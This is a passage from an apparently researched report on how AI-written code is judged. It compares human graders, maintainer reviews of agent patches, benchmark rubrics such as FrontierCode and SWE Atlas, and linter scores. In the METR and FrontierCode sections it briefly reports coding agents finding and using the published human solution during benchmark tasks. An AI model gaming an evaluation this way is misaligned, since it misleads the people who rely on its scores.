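|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.22 | 0.63 | 1.79 |
| Elegance | 0.10 | 0.59 | 1.25 |
| Readability | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
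| Documentation | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.57 |

Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions, but no group reached that on any skill. The highest alpha was 0.45, for one group's correctness grades.

AC2, a version of Gwet's statistic for ordered grades, is much higher than alpha, although its averages also fall short of 0.667. The two statistics probably differ because only about 10% of the grades were below B−. Graders agreed that most projects belonged in the upper part of the scale, which keeps AC2 fairly high, but they hardly agreed on which projects were better. Alpha is therefore more relevant for comparing two decent repositories.

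Graders sometimes disagreed because they had different priorities. One simulation completed all the basic tasks and some of the optional ones but opened three windows, one of which did nothing visible. Its four correctness grades were D, C−, B+ and A+. The two stricter graders focused on the extra windows, while the other two focused on what the students had achieved. Another project got a C, a B−, an A− and an A++ for elegance. The grader who gave the C objected to repetitive code, while the one who gave the A− called the implementation solid.

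The largest disagreement in the same group arose because one project didn't compile for two of the graders. It got two Fs, an A and an A+ for correctness. The researchers had accidentally added some files while anonymizing the projects and had asked everyone to delete them, but some graders may not have done so. Setup problems can lower human grades as well as Pylint scores.

Of the 22 graders who didn't notice the repeated project, only one gave it the same four grades both times. Yet 24 of the 28 graders said in interviews that they had graded consistently. Each grader saw only one repeat, so the experiment can't show which individuals were unreliable. The average change was also less than two steps, the difference between an A and a B+.

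Individual graders were more consistent with themselves on elegance and readability than on correctness, even though they agreed with each other least on readability and documentation. Messer and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers have settled preferences about style. If so, having the same person grade again would mostly reproduce that person's taste, and a study needs different graders to measure how much taste affects the grades.

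The rubric probably contributed to the disagreement. A program earned a D for correctness if it worked incorrectly on "some" inputs and a C if it worked on the "majority", but a program can fit both descriptions. More precise levels might help, though Messer and colleagues warn that a stricter rubric would suit a less open assignment. A rubric for repositories as different as a WordPress plugin and a learning platform would have the same problem.

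### Ten developers rating readability

Agreement was much higher in a study of short programs. In *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues, 2024), ten Java developers at the software company JetBrains rated 30 snippets of up to 50 lines, all written by ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. They scored each one from 1 to 5 for overall readability and for 12 related aspects.

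| Aspect | ICC |
|---|---|
| Logical separation of functionality | 0.81 |
| Nesting | 0.80 |
| Clear goal | 0.79 |
| Overall readability | 0.78 |
| Length | 0.78 |
| One action per line | 0.76 |
| Reads from top to bottom | 0.75 |
| Right amount of explanation | 0.74 |
| Formatting and style | 0.70 |
| Named constants instead of unexplained numbers | 0.69 |
| Naming | 0.67 |
| Familiar patterns | 0.53 |
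| Visual balance of coloured blocks | −0.03 |

The lowest figure, for "balance in the color blocks", probably reflects a bad question, since participants' informal comments suggested that they hadn't understood the phrase. Naming was among the aspects most strongly correlated with overall readability, but developers agreed less about it than about nesting or length, which are also easier for a program to count.

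Sergeyuk and colleagues found low agreement in an earlier study that used the same snippets. The developers in that study came from very different companies, while these ten had all worked on a shared codebase. The researchers think this common background may explain the improvement, but they also changed the statistic and avoided missing ratings. If the background is the reason, a panel from one company may agree largely because its members learned the same conventions, and a panel from elsewhere could agree just as well on different ones.

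The values 0.78 and 0.05 don't show that professionals are about fifteen times as consistent as students. Sergeyuk and colleagues don't state whether their ICC is for one developer or for the average of all ten. If it is for the average, the formula above gives about 0.26 for a single developer. A 50-line snippet is also much easier to understand than a project of 1,345 lines, so good agreement on snippets may not carry over to repositories.

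### GitHub's trial of Copilot

In November 2024, GitHub published a randomized trial of Copilot, its AI assistant. GitHub's own customer research team ran the trial, and the company had a commercial interest in a good result because it sells Copilot. But random assignment and blind review are strengths of the design.

GitHub recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience and randomly assigned them to work with Copilot or without AI. They had to write part of a web server for fictional restaurant reviews. GitHub received 202 valid programs, 104 from the Copilot group and 98 from the group without AI, and ran ten tests on each. Developers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot Research Claims Code Quality Gains in Addition to Productivity* (2024) gives the original figure of 56%, which GitHub corrected after removing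 an invalid submission.

The reviewers in the second phase were 25 developers whose own programs had passed every test. They reviewed anonymized programs without knowing who had used Copilot. They marked errors line by line using a rubric, rated each program and decided whether to approve it.

| Reviewers' results | With Copilot | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per program | 4.63 | 5.35 |
| Lines per program | 84.3 | 85.7 |
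| Lines per error | 18.2 | 16.0 |

GitHub's headline figure was that programs written with Copilot had 13.6% more lines of code per error. They had about 13% fewer errors per program, a difference of 0.72 errors in a program of 85 lines. The programs were almost equally long, so it makes little difference here whether errors are counted per line or per program, unlike in the comparisons of AI and human functions.

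Reviewers rated programs written with Copilot 4.16% higher for conciseness, 3.62% for readability, 2.94% for reliability and 2.47% for maintainability than programs written without it, although GitHub's text gives these gains as 1–3%. They were also 5% more likely to approve the Copilot programs. All the differences were statistically significant, but most developers would probably not notice them in daily work.

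The error measure attracted the most criticism. An "error" in the review was anything that made the code harder to understand, such as an unclear name, a long line, missing documentation or repeated code, but bugs didn't count. TechRadar's *Code written by OpenAI and praised by GitHub may not be as good as Github says* reports this objection from the developer Dan Cîmpianu, who also criticized GitHub for giving percentage differences without baselines. GitHub measured bugs separately through the tests, but a reader who saw only "fewer errors" could easily think it meant fewer bugs. A linter also reports much of what the reviewers counted as errors. This part of the trial therefore used human reviewers for work that Pylint could partly have done, and provided less information about the design problems that people are better at finding.

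Cîmpianu also objected that the task was simple and that Copilot's training data probably covered it well (Computing, *Does GitHub's Copilot AI really "improve code quality"?*), and that independent reviewers would have been more reliable than participants in the trial (Neowin, *GitHub's claims under scrutiny over Copilot's questionable code quality metrics*). The objection about reviewers has some force even though the review was blind. If Copilot users were more likely to pass the tests, they were probably a majority of the reviewers, and they may have preferred code that resembled their own.

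GitHub reports 1,293 reviews, with at least ten for each program reviewed, so at most 129 of the 202 programs can have been reviewed. GitHub doesn't explain how it chose them. If it mainly chose programs that passed the tests, for example, the comparison would mainly be between the more successful programs in each group.

The trial is reasonable evidence that Copilot in 2024 didn't make short, routine programs less readable. It provides very little evidence about repositories, where a developer has to fit new code into a large existing design. Borg (2025) describes a later experiment that comes closer to that question. It is preregistered, has two phases, and is based on the idea that maintainable code should be easy for someone other than its author to change.

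### Grading whole AI-assisted projects

*From Specifications to Implementation in the Gen-AI Era* (Wang, Beigi Rizi and colleagues, 2026) examined complete applications from a software engineering course at the University of British Columbia. In early 2025, 69 students in 18 groups each built a phone app with its own server, and reported how much they had relied on AI. At the implementation stage, groups with high reliance averaged 88.1 out of 100 and the rest averaged 84.3. At the testing stage, the high-reliance groups averaged 79.6 and the rest averaged 81.2. Neither difference was statistically significant.

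With only 18 groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The students also estimated their own reliance on AI, and better groups may have used it differently. The grades therefore show only that heavy users didn't do obviously better or worse, which doesn't rule out an effect of AI on quality.

In a second study, two developers with 4.5 and 2 years of industry experience used Cursor and the model Claude Sonnet 4 to build an app that helps a group of friends choose a film. They tried several ways of instructing the AI, running the tools three times for each and keeping the version that seemed most complete and correct. Two of the researchers then assessed the kept versions on project structure, completeness, correctness, maintainability, security and performance, criteria based on the ISO quality standard. They checked each other's findings, disagreed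 on about 5% of them, and brought in a third researcher when discussion didn't resolve a disagreement.

The app produced from a single request, after one hour of preparation, lacked features and wouldn't run. All the researchers agreed that starting again would be easier than repairing it. When the developers wrote detailed specifications, requested one component at a time and corrected each before moving on, they had a working app after about 40 hours. It still had occasional security, performance and maintainability problems, but these were easier to find and fix.

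The 5% disagreement is hard to compare with Messer's less consistent results because Wang's assessors looked at each other's findings, while Messer's graders worked separately. The figure is also not corrected for chance. The assessors belonged to the research team and presumably knew how each version had been made, so they may have expected the more careful method to win. That is unlikely to explain why the first app wouldn't run, but it could have affected the finer judgements about maintainability. Since the models are from 2025, the study is more useful as an example of how to grade a whole project than as a guide to what current agents can build.

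### Whether an AI label changes the judgement

Reviewers report being more suspicious of AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* and found that 64.9% initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones. If they still had doubts about a change, 43.9% would block it if it was AI-written, compared with 19.4% if it was human-written. Most of the recent experiments on whether such attitudes affect judgements of identical code have found little or no effect on ratings of the code itself.

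Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed engineers the same code with different descriptions of how its author had made it. Reviewers rated the author's competence 9% lower when they believed the author had used AI. According to Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025), the 1,026 participants reviewed a Python snippet, and the average competence rating was 6.80 without the AI label and 6.18 with it. The penalty was 0.83 points for women and 0.41 for men. Ratings of the work itself, however, averaged 7.02 without the label and 6.90 with it, a difference that Dataconomy reports as not significant.

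Reviewers who are familiar with AI may not penalize its use. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four code snippets. The researchers randomly varied whether each snippet's author was described as junior or very senior, and whether the author was described as having used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. Of the participants, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves. This fits the experiment by Acar and colleagues, in which the penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI.

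The engineers may not always have noticed the AI label, which was part of a short commit message. But they rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it supposedly came from a junior developer. A study that hides AI use but shows job titles could therefore still make a biased comparison, especially if junior and senior developers use AI at different rates.

Two other experiments asked for decisions instead of ratings. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, asked 385 people to accept or reject a suggested revision labelled as human-written or AI-written. They found no supported effect of the label, but people accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. This is a reason for caution about expert review of large repositories, which are usually far more complex than the code in an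 experiment.

In the study by Iannone and colleagues, 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between pairs of security patches. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written all the patches, but the researchers then told participants that a person had written one patch in each pair and an AI the other, and let them choose again. Participants showed signs of switching towards the supposedly human patch, and some openly gave its supposed origin as their reason, though most ignored the information. A forced choice may be especially sensitive to labels, because even a weak preference can decide between two patches that seem equally good.

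Greater suspicion of AI-generated code can lead to better checking, so it isn't always a bias. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 participants searched and checked more when they knew that code was machine-generated, and repaired it more successfully. In real repositories, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human code. The reviewers may have distrusted the AI-generated code, or it may have had more problems, and this kind of field data can't separate the two explanations.

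### Blinding, training and adjudication

Blinding means hiding who or what wrote the code. Asking reviewers to ignore the author instead is unlikely to work. Butler and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which every participant looked at the author's picture on a pull request, although only 2% reported doing so.

For a short program, removing names and labels may be enough to hide whether AI wrote it, because participants in the 2024 laboratory study couldn't reliably recognize machine-generated code without help. A repository has many more clues, so a researcher would also have to remove configuration files for AI tools, comments that mention those tools, and co-author lines in commit messages. Removing the whole commit history would be safer, but it would also take away explanations that help reviewers judge the design. Researchers can check the blinding by asking reviewers at the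 end to guess which repositories AI wrote. If the reviewers do much better than chance, the blinding failed.

Training gives reviewers a shared idea of what each rubric level means. Before grading starts, they can mark a few sample repositories separately, compare their scores and rewrite any level that they interpreted differently. Messer and colleagues cite a workshop after which teaching assistants' grades varied less. They also cite a review of 75 studies, which found rubrics more reliable when they were specific to the topic and came with examples or training. Experience alone may not make graders more consistent. In Messer and colleagues' own experiment, graders with up to a year of experience agreed with each other no better than beginners did.

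Using several graders reduces the effect of any one person's strictness or mood, but not of a preference they all share, such as one for heavily commented code. Recruiting graders from different companies helps, as does having each one grade both AI-assisted and human repositories, so that a strict grader doesn't lower the scores of only one group.

Adjudication produces a final score when graders disagree, usually through discussion or a decision by a third person. It can catch plain mistakes, such as when a grader overlooked the tests or couldn't compile the program. But graders may also give way to a confident or senior colleague, and their scores are no longer independent once they have discussed them. A study should therefore calculate agreement from the original scores. Wang and colleagues did this when they sorted students' comments about AI into categories. Two researchers agreed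 on about 79% of their decisions about tasks at first, and after discussion only 4% remained for the whole team to settle. Reporting only the 4% would have made the categories seem much clearer than they were.

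## Maintainers' verdicts on AI-written changes that pass tests

Most benchmarks for coding agents count a change as a success if it passes specified tests. Maintainers also consider whether the change is readable, fits the project's conventions and includes its own tests. When researchers asked maintainers to review changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, the maintainers rejected many of them.

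### How SWE-bench Verified grades a change

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent gets the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, and must produce a patch, a set of edits to the files.

The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, so these tests check that the problem is gone. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so these tests check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch has to pass both groups. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) ran 18 models with GitHub's command-line coding agent in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, and the models solved between 64.0% and 89.4% of the tasks.

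Goel and colleagues give an invented example of what the tests can miss. A function that reads dates crashes when it receives an empty string, and the developers fix it with two lines. An agent also fixes it, but adds a check on the input's type, leaves in a logging line from its debugging and renames a variable. Both patches pass, so they get the same grade. The tests would also miss copied code, outdated documentation and wrong results for untested inputs. The grader restores the project's test files before running them, so any tests the agent writes don't affect its grade.

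High scores on SWE-bench Verified may partly reflect memory, because the issues and their fixes are public and a model may have seen them in training. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on the benchmark for this reason, according to *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026).

### Fifteen changes, none ready to merge

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an early comparison of test results with human review in its August 2025 *Research Update*. The study used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

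An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted the tasks without seeing the original developers' tests. It passed those tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then read 15 of its changes, excluding runs where the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. They judged that none could be merged without substantial extra work.

They looked for five kinds of fault, and a single one was enough to disqualify a change.

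| Fault | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Linting, formatting or data-type problems | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 2 of 4 |

The most important limitation is that the sample had only four changes. If half of all passing changes were mergeable, a sample of four would still have a 1 in 16 chance of containing none. However, every change had at least three of the five faults, so none was close to mergeable.

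METR estimated that the changes that passed would take 26 minutes each to repair on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a task. The average for all 15 changes was 42 minutes. These are rough guesses by people who didn't maintain the projects. Some repairs, such as correcting the layout, would be easy, but writing the missing tests requires understanding what could go wrong.

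Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict rules on tests and documentation, so a smaller project might have accepted some of the changes. METR also used a simple agent and thought better tools or project-specific instructions could narrow the gap.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026 METR published a larger study with four maintainers as reviewers. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one on pytest (a testing tool). Their projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

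The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 appear to be failed patches that METR included to check whether the tests reject good work. The tests seem to do so rarely, since the maintainers found a valid patch among the failures for only one of 27 issues.

METR put each patch into a private copy of the repository on GitHub, and maintainers reviewed it without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written it. They accepted the patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR asked them to ignore whether the patch included tests, because it hadn't told the agents to write proper ones. This instruction was lenient, since every change that passed in the 2025 study had too few tests.

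On average, the share of tasks with a patch that maintainers accepted was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share with a patch that passed the tests. METR's main figure, which adjusts for how strict the maintainers were, is a gap of 24.2 points. By that adjusted standard, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed.

Maintainers rejected some patches for bad style or ignored conventions, as one would expect from human review, and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem, which the tests are supposed to catch. The reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 got hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches failed only on code quality, where the older model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

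### Why a 34% acceptance rate becomes 50%

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the objections were probably small. A different maintainer may have handled the original review, and a project's standards can change over the years.

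METR used this 68% as the baseline and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. If maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, the adjusted rate would be

0.34 / 0.68 = 0.50, or 50%.

Suppose maintainers accept 68% of mergeable patches and never accept a bad one. If a model produces a mergeable patch for half of the tasks, they will accept its patches for 34% of the tasks, and dividing 34% by 0.68 gives the true rate of 50%. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the adjusted rate is too high. The test results need no such adjustment, because the original human patches all pass.

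The two published gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and got a patch accepted on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. The comparison favors the human patches, which had usually gone through rounds of comments and revision before the projects merged them, while the agents had one attempt.

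The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. Dividing 34% by those baselines would give anything from 63% to 43%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Small objections don't account for the whole gap, though. When METR counted a patch as a success if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

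METR doesn't claim that agents can't satisfy maintainers. In ordinary work, a reviewer would comment on the patch and the agent would revise it, and many complaints about style might disappear after one round. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed an automated grader, but they didn't have the linter and test results they would normally see. The newest model in the study is from 2025, and current models may do better. METR found some sign that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the evidence was weak and mostly disappeared when METR included only the leading models.

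The human patches for these tasks changed about 17 lines on average, so the study covers small corrections to well-organized repositories. It doesn't show whether maintainers would want a repository that agents had written from the start.

### Maintainers' standards as a scoring system

Asking maintainers to review every patch by every new model would be slow and expensive. For its FrontierCode benchmark, the company Cognition has maintainers write down their standards once, so that an automated system can apply them repeatedly. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents.

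*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote the first 150 tasks for repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are deliberately short, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. The agent has to work out the rest from the repository, as a new contributor would.

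Each task has weighted rubric items and blocking criteria, which cover faults that would make a maintainer refuse the change. Suppose a task for the booking program asks for a new cancellation rule. One blocking criterion might be that existing bookings still work, and the rubric might have three items weighted 5, 3 and 2. A solution that meets the blocking criteria and the first and third rubric items scores 70%, while one that meets all three items but breaks existing bookings scores 0.

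Cognition runs each model five times and averages the scores. If the five scores were 70%, 0%, 100%, 0% and 80%, the model's FrontierCode score would be 50%, and its pass rate, the share of runs that clear every blocking criterion, would be 60%. A model with a 100% pass rate would also score 50% if it earned half of the rubric points each time. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Even the pass rate only predicts that share, because Cognition applies the maintainers' written criteria instead of asking them about each solution.

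In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, but this is the company's assessment of its own benchmark.

Version 1.1 added a penalty for cheating. A run scores zero if the agent consulted a source that contained the solution, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description by the research group Epoch AI. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* followed on 27 October 2026 with tasks from more repositories, 43% more blocking criteria and larger changes. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if an issue describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code, the agent should find and fix both.

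These are the scores of six of the eight models that Cognition compared on both versions.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

The October scores can't be compared directly with those from June because the tasks are different, but the table shows how much the results depend on the criteria and tasks. The six models are within about 10 points of each other on version 1.1 but spread over 28 points on version 2.0, where SWE-2 drops from third place to fifth. The comparison predates Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

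Another benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench from the data company Snorkel, reports a "basic" rate, which leaves out design preferences and the score of a "taste judge", and a "tasteful" rate, which includes both. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives these figures from July.

| Model | Basic | Tasteful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
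| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on the basic rate and last on the tasteful rate. METR's maintainers had similar complaints about its predecessor, GPT-5, so the result is less likely to be only a quirk of Snorkel's judge. A company that chooses a model by test results alone could pick the one whose code its developers would like least.

### Edits that the tests didn't require

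Maintainers sometimes reject a patch because it changes more than it needs to. Goel and colleagues looked for unneeded edits in 7,660 patches that had passed their tests. Most of the patches were for SWE-bench Verified, and 932 were for DeepSWE, a set of 113 larger tasks in five programming languages. They divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. In the example with the date function, only one of the agent's four blocks is needed.

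On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Tests made up 61% of the edits that the benchmark didn't require and documentation another 13%, and a maintainer might welcome both. When the researchers planted small bugs in the repaired code, the agents' added tests caught 68% of them, compared with 77% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests also caught 23% of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

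For code alone, an average of 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in the developers' patches. These averages understate the share of unneeded code, because a patch with a single block of code can't contain an unneeded one. In one of the paper's analyses, which pooled the blocks from all patches, about a quarter of the agents' blocks and a third of the developers' were unneeded.

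Code can be useful even if no test depends on it, so the researchers added a stricter check. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote short scripts that called the changed code. The researchers ran these scripts on the agent's patch, on the same patch without the block being checked, and on the developers' version. If the developers' version behaved like the full patch, they counted the block as needed. This check reversed the result, as the share of unneeded code fell to 7.5% for agents and 3.0% for developers.

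But the stricter check favours the developers. It uses their fix as the standard, so nearly any block of theirs that affects behaviour will count as needed, while an agent's block has to match what they did. When Goel and colleagues counted every block that affected behaviour as needed, the agents again had slightly less unneeded code than the developers (2.2% against 3.0%). Whether agents write more unnecessary code than people therefore depends on how "unnecessary" is defined. The researchers have prepared a study in which people judge the blocks, but haven't yet collected the judgements.

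Of the agents' blocks of code that the tests didn't need, 89% changed what the program does, for instance by hiding an error on a similar input. About half of those blocks, 45% of the total, changed its behaviour in a way that the developers' fix didn't. Any of these changes could be an improvement or a new bug, and a maintainer would have to read the code to find out.

Models with almost the same test results also left very different amounts of unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and left 0.34 unneeded blocks of code per task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% and left 1.23. On the larger DeepSWE tasks, the models that solved more tended to leave more unneeded code.

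Removing unneeded code afterwards only partly works. When models were asked to justify every edit and drop those they couldn't, they removed 36% of the unneeded code, and about two thirds of what they removed was unneeded. A program that removed any block the available tests didn't require caught 67% of the unneeded code, but it also removed more needed code than the models did, and 11% of the patches it trimmed no longer solved the task.

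### How well language models apply a rubric

Benchmarks that use rubrics require grading thousands of solutions, and language models increasingly do this grading. Raghavendra and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI tested how well a model grades solutions to SWE Atlas, their set of 284 tasks on understanding, testing and reorganizing code.

Each rubric item in SWE Atlas is a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent moved a certain piece of code into a shared package. The grading model gets the task, the agent's answer and one item, with instructions not to assess quality independently. Three experts checked the rubrics beforehand, and the researchers deleted any item that at least two experts found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

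People and three models graded the same 200 items. Agreement with the human grades, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate comparison, agreement among three newer models ranged from 0.74 to 0.84. When Opus 4.5 graded 510 items five times each, it gave the same answer every time on 99.2% of them.

These figures are much higher than those for the student graders in Messer and colleagues' experiment, but the students had to judge how elegant a whole program was, while the models only had to check whether a specific thing was present. High agreement shows that a model can apply a well-written list, but not whether the list contains what a maintainer cares about. The sample of 200 is also small, and all the solutions came from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so two of the three graders were partly grading their own solutions.

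Small grading errors add up when a solution has to satisfy every required item. If a task has ten such items and the grader is right about each 95% of the time, a perfect solution will pass all ten only about 60% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. All-or-nothing rules can therefore make agents look worse than they are. An average over many items is less sensitive to grading errors.

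Even so, the rubrics catch problems that tests miss. On the 70 tasks that involved reorganizing code without changing what it does, Raghavendra and colleagues found that every model they compared passed the tests 60% to 80% of the time, but pass rates on the required rubric items were roughly 15 to 40 percentage points lower. Agents often created the new structure but left the old code in place. In one task on k6, a tool for testing websites under heavy load, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new function but kept the two older ones it was supposed to replace. This solution also failed a test for a different reason, but leftover code can pass every test because the program still runs correctly with both versions in it.

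Models may be less reliable on broader questions. While preparing their study of human judgements, Goel and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra whether each of 80 blocks of code was required or excessive. The two models agreed on 72 blocks, with a kappa of 0.63, lower than for any pair of models in the SWE Atlas comparison. This is only weak evidence because the tasks and models were different, but judging whether code is excessive is closer to what a maintainer does than checking whether a function has moved to another file.

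## How far automated scores match reviewers, and why they disagree

If automated scores closely matched expert judgement, researchers could grade thousands of repositories without reading them. Testing this properly means giving the same repositories a linter score, structural counts and a manual grade, then calculating how strongly the three correlate. No published study appears to have done all of this for AI-assisted repositories. The closest ones use only some of the measures, cover only single files, or rely on merge decisions instead of grades.

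### Whole projects with both scores and human ratings

Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, came closest to comparing automated scores with reviewers' judgments. They had three models from 2025 each build the same Python program three times, through a fixed series of 14 requests. The program compares the DNA of several species and draws their family tree. The researchers repaired simple errors in the seven programs that wouldn't run, then ran seven tests on all nine and analysed them with SonarQube. Ten developers reviewed one program from each model and chose the one they would prefer to work on.

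| Reviewed program | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, out of 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| SonarQube maintainability rating | A | A | A |
| Code smells | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Estimated repair time | 64 minutes | 41 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Debt ratio | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Developers who chose it | 0 | 6 | 4 |

SonarQube gave all nine programs an A for security, reliability and maintainability, so its ratings couldn't predict anyone's preference. The reviewers did see differences, and some complained that the GPT-4.1 program had a chaotic structure, poor comments and fixed values where a user would need settings.

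Szych and Schwerk conclude that the automated results favoured DeepSeek while the developers leaned towards Claude. That conclusion depends on which SonarQube measure is used. DeepSeek's program has the shortest repair time, but Claude's has the lowest debt ratio, which ranks the three programs in the same order as the developers did. The two measures give different rankings because the debt ratio accounts for program length. If SonarQube used its default formula, the figures imply that Claude's program had roughly 700 lines and the other two about 300 each.

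Three programs are too few for either the agreement or the disagreement to mean much. A random ordering would match the developers' one time in six, and ten people choosing at random would often split 6 to 4. The reviewers also didn't see Claude's most successful attempt, because another version passed three tests.

*ICAE-Bench* (2026) has a much larger sample but no linter. Three graduate annotators scored the design quality of 200 AI-generated repositories from 0 to 100. Their average score for each repository had a correlation of 0.47 with an automated critic's score, and the two scores typically differed by 18 points. The annotators also differed a lot among themselves. The intraclass correlation for a single annotator was 0.37 excluding differences in strictness and 0.22 including them.

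*Introduction of Static Quality Analysis in Small and Medium-Sized Software Enterprises* (Gleirscher, Golubitskiy and colleagues, 2016), which predates AI assistants, compared static analysis of five complete systems with the opinions of people the researchers worked with at five companies. The systems ranged from 100,000 to 560,000 lines. The researchers searched for copied code, likely bugs and departures from the intended architecture, and combined the results in a quality model. They had expected the results to match people's opinions well, but the two differed on many aspects of quality. Most of these people were judging their own company's product, so the mismatch could come from the model, their loyalty or both.

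Automated scores may work better for averages than for individual cases. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) tested several automatic measures on AI-written descriptions of traffic scenes, mainly how closely the text matched a reference and whether it compiled. All correlated with expert ratings across the dataset, but much more weakly for individual files. If the same is true of linters, Pylint scores could help compare two coding agents over hundreds of repositories but be a poor guide to the quality of a single repository.

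### Three tools compared with expert ratings of 304 Java files

*Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) directly compares scores from CodeHealth, the Maintainability Index and SonarQube with expert ratings of 304 individual Java files, all human-written, from five open-source projects. The ratings came from an earlier dataset by other researchers, for which 70 developers from 17 companies made about 2,000 assessments. At least three developers rated each file on a four-point scale for readability, understandability, complexity, modularity and overall maintainability.

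Borg and colleagues used the experts' majority overall rating for each file and counted the two best levels as maintainable. By this measure, 78% of the files were maintainable. The experts disagreed substantially on 17% of the files in the dataset, a disagreement that the majority rating can hide.

The main result is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the files a tool calls maintainable that the experts also considered maintainable. Recall (R) is the share of the maintainable files that the tool finds. Then

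F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The Maintainability Index had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.92, which gives an F1 score of 0.90. F1 depends on a tool's pass mark, unlike the AUC, which here is the probability that a measure ranks a random maintainable file above a random unmaintainable one.

| Method | F1 for maintainable files | F1 for unmaintainable files | AUC |
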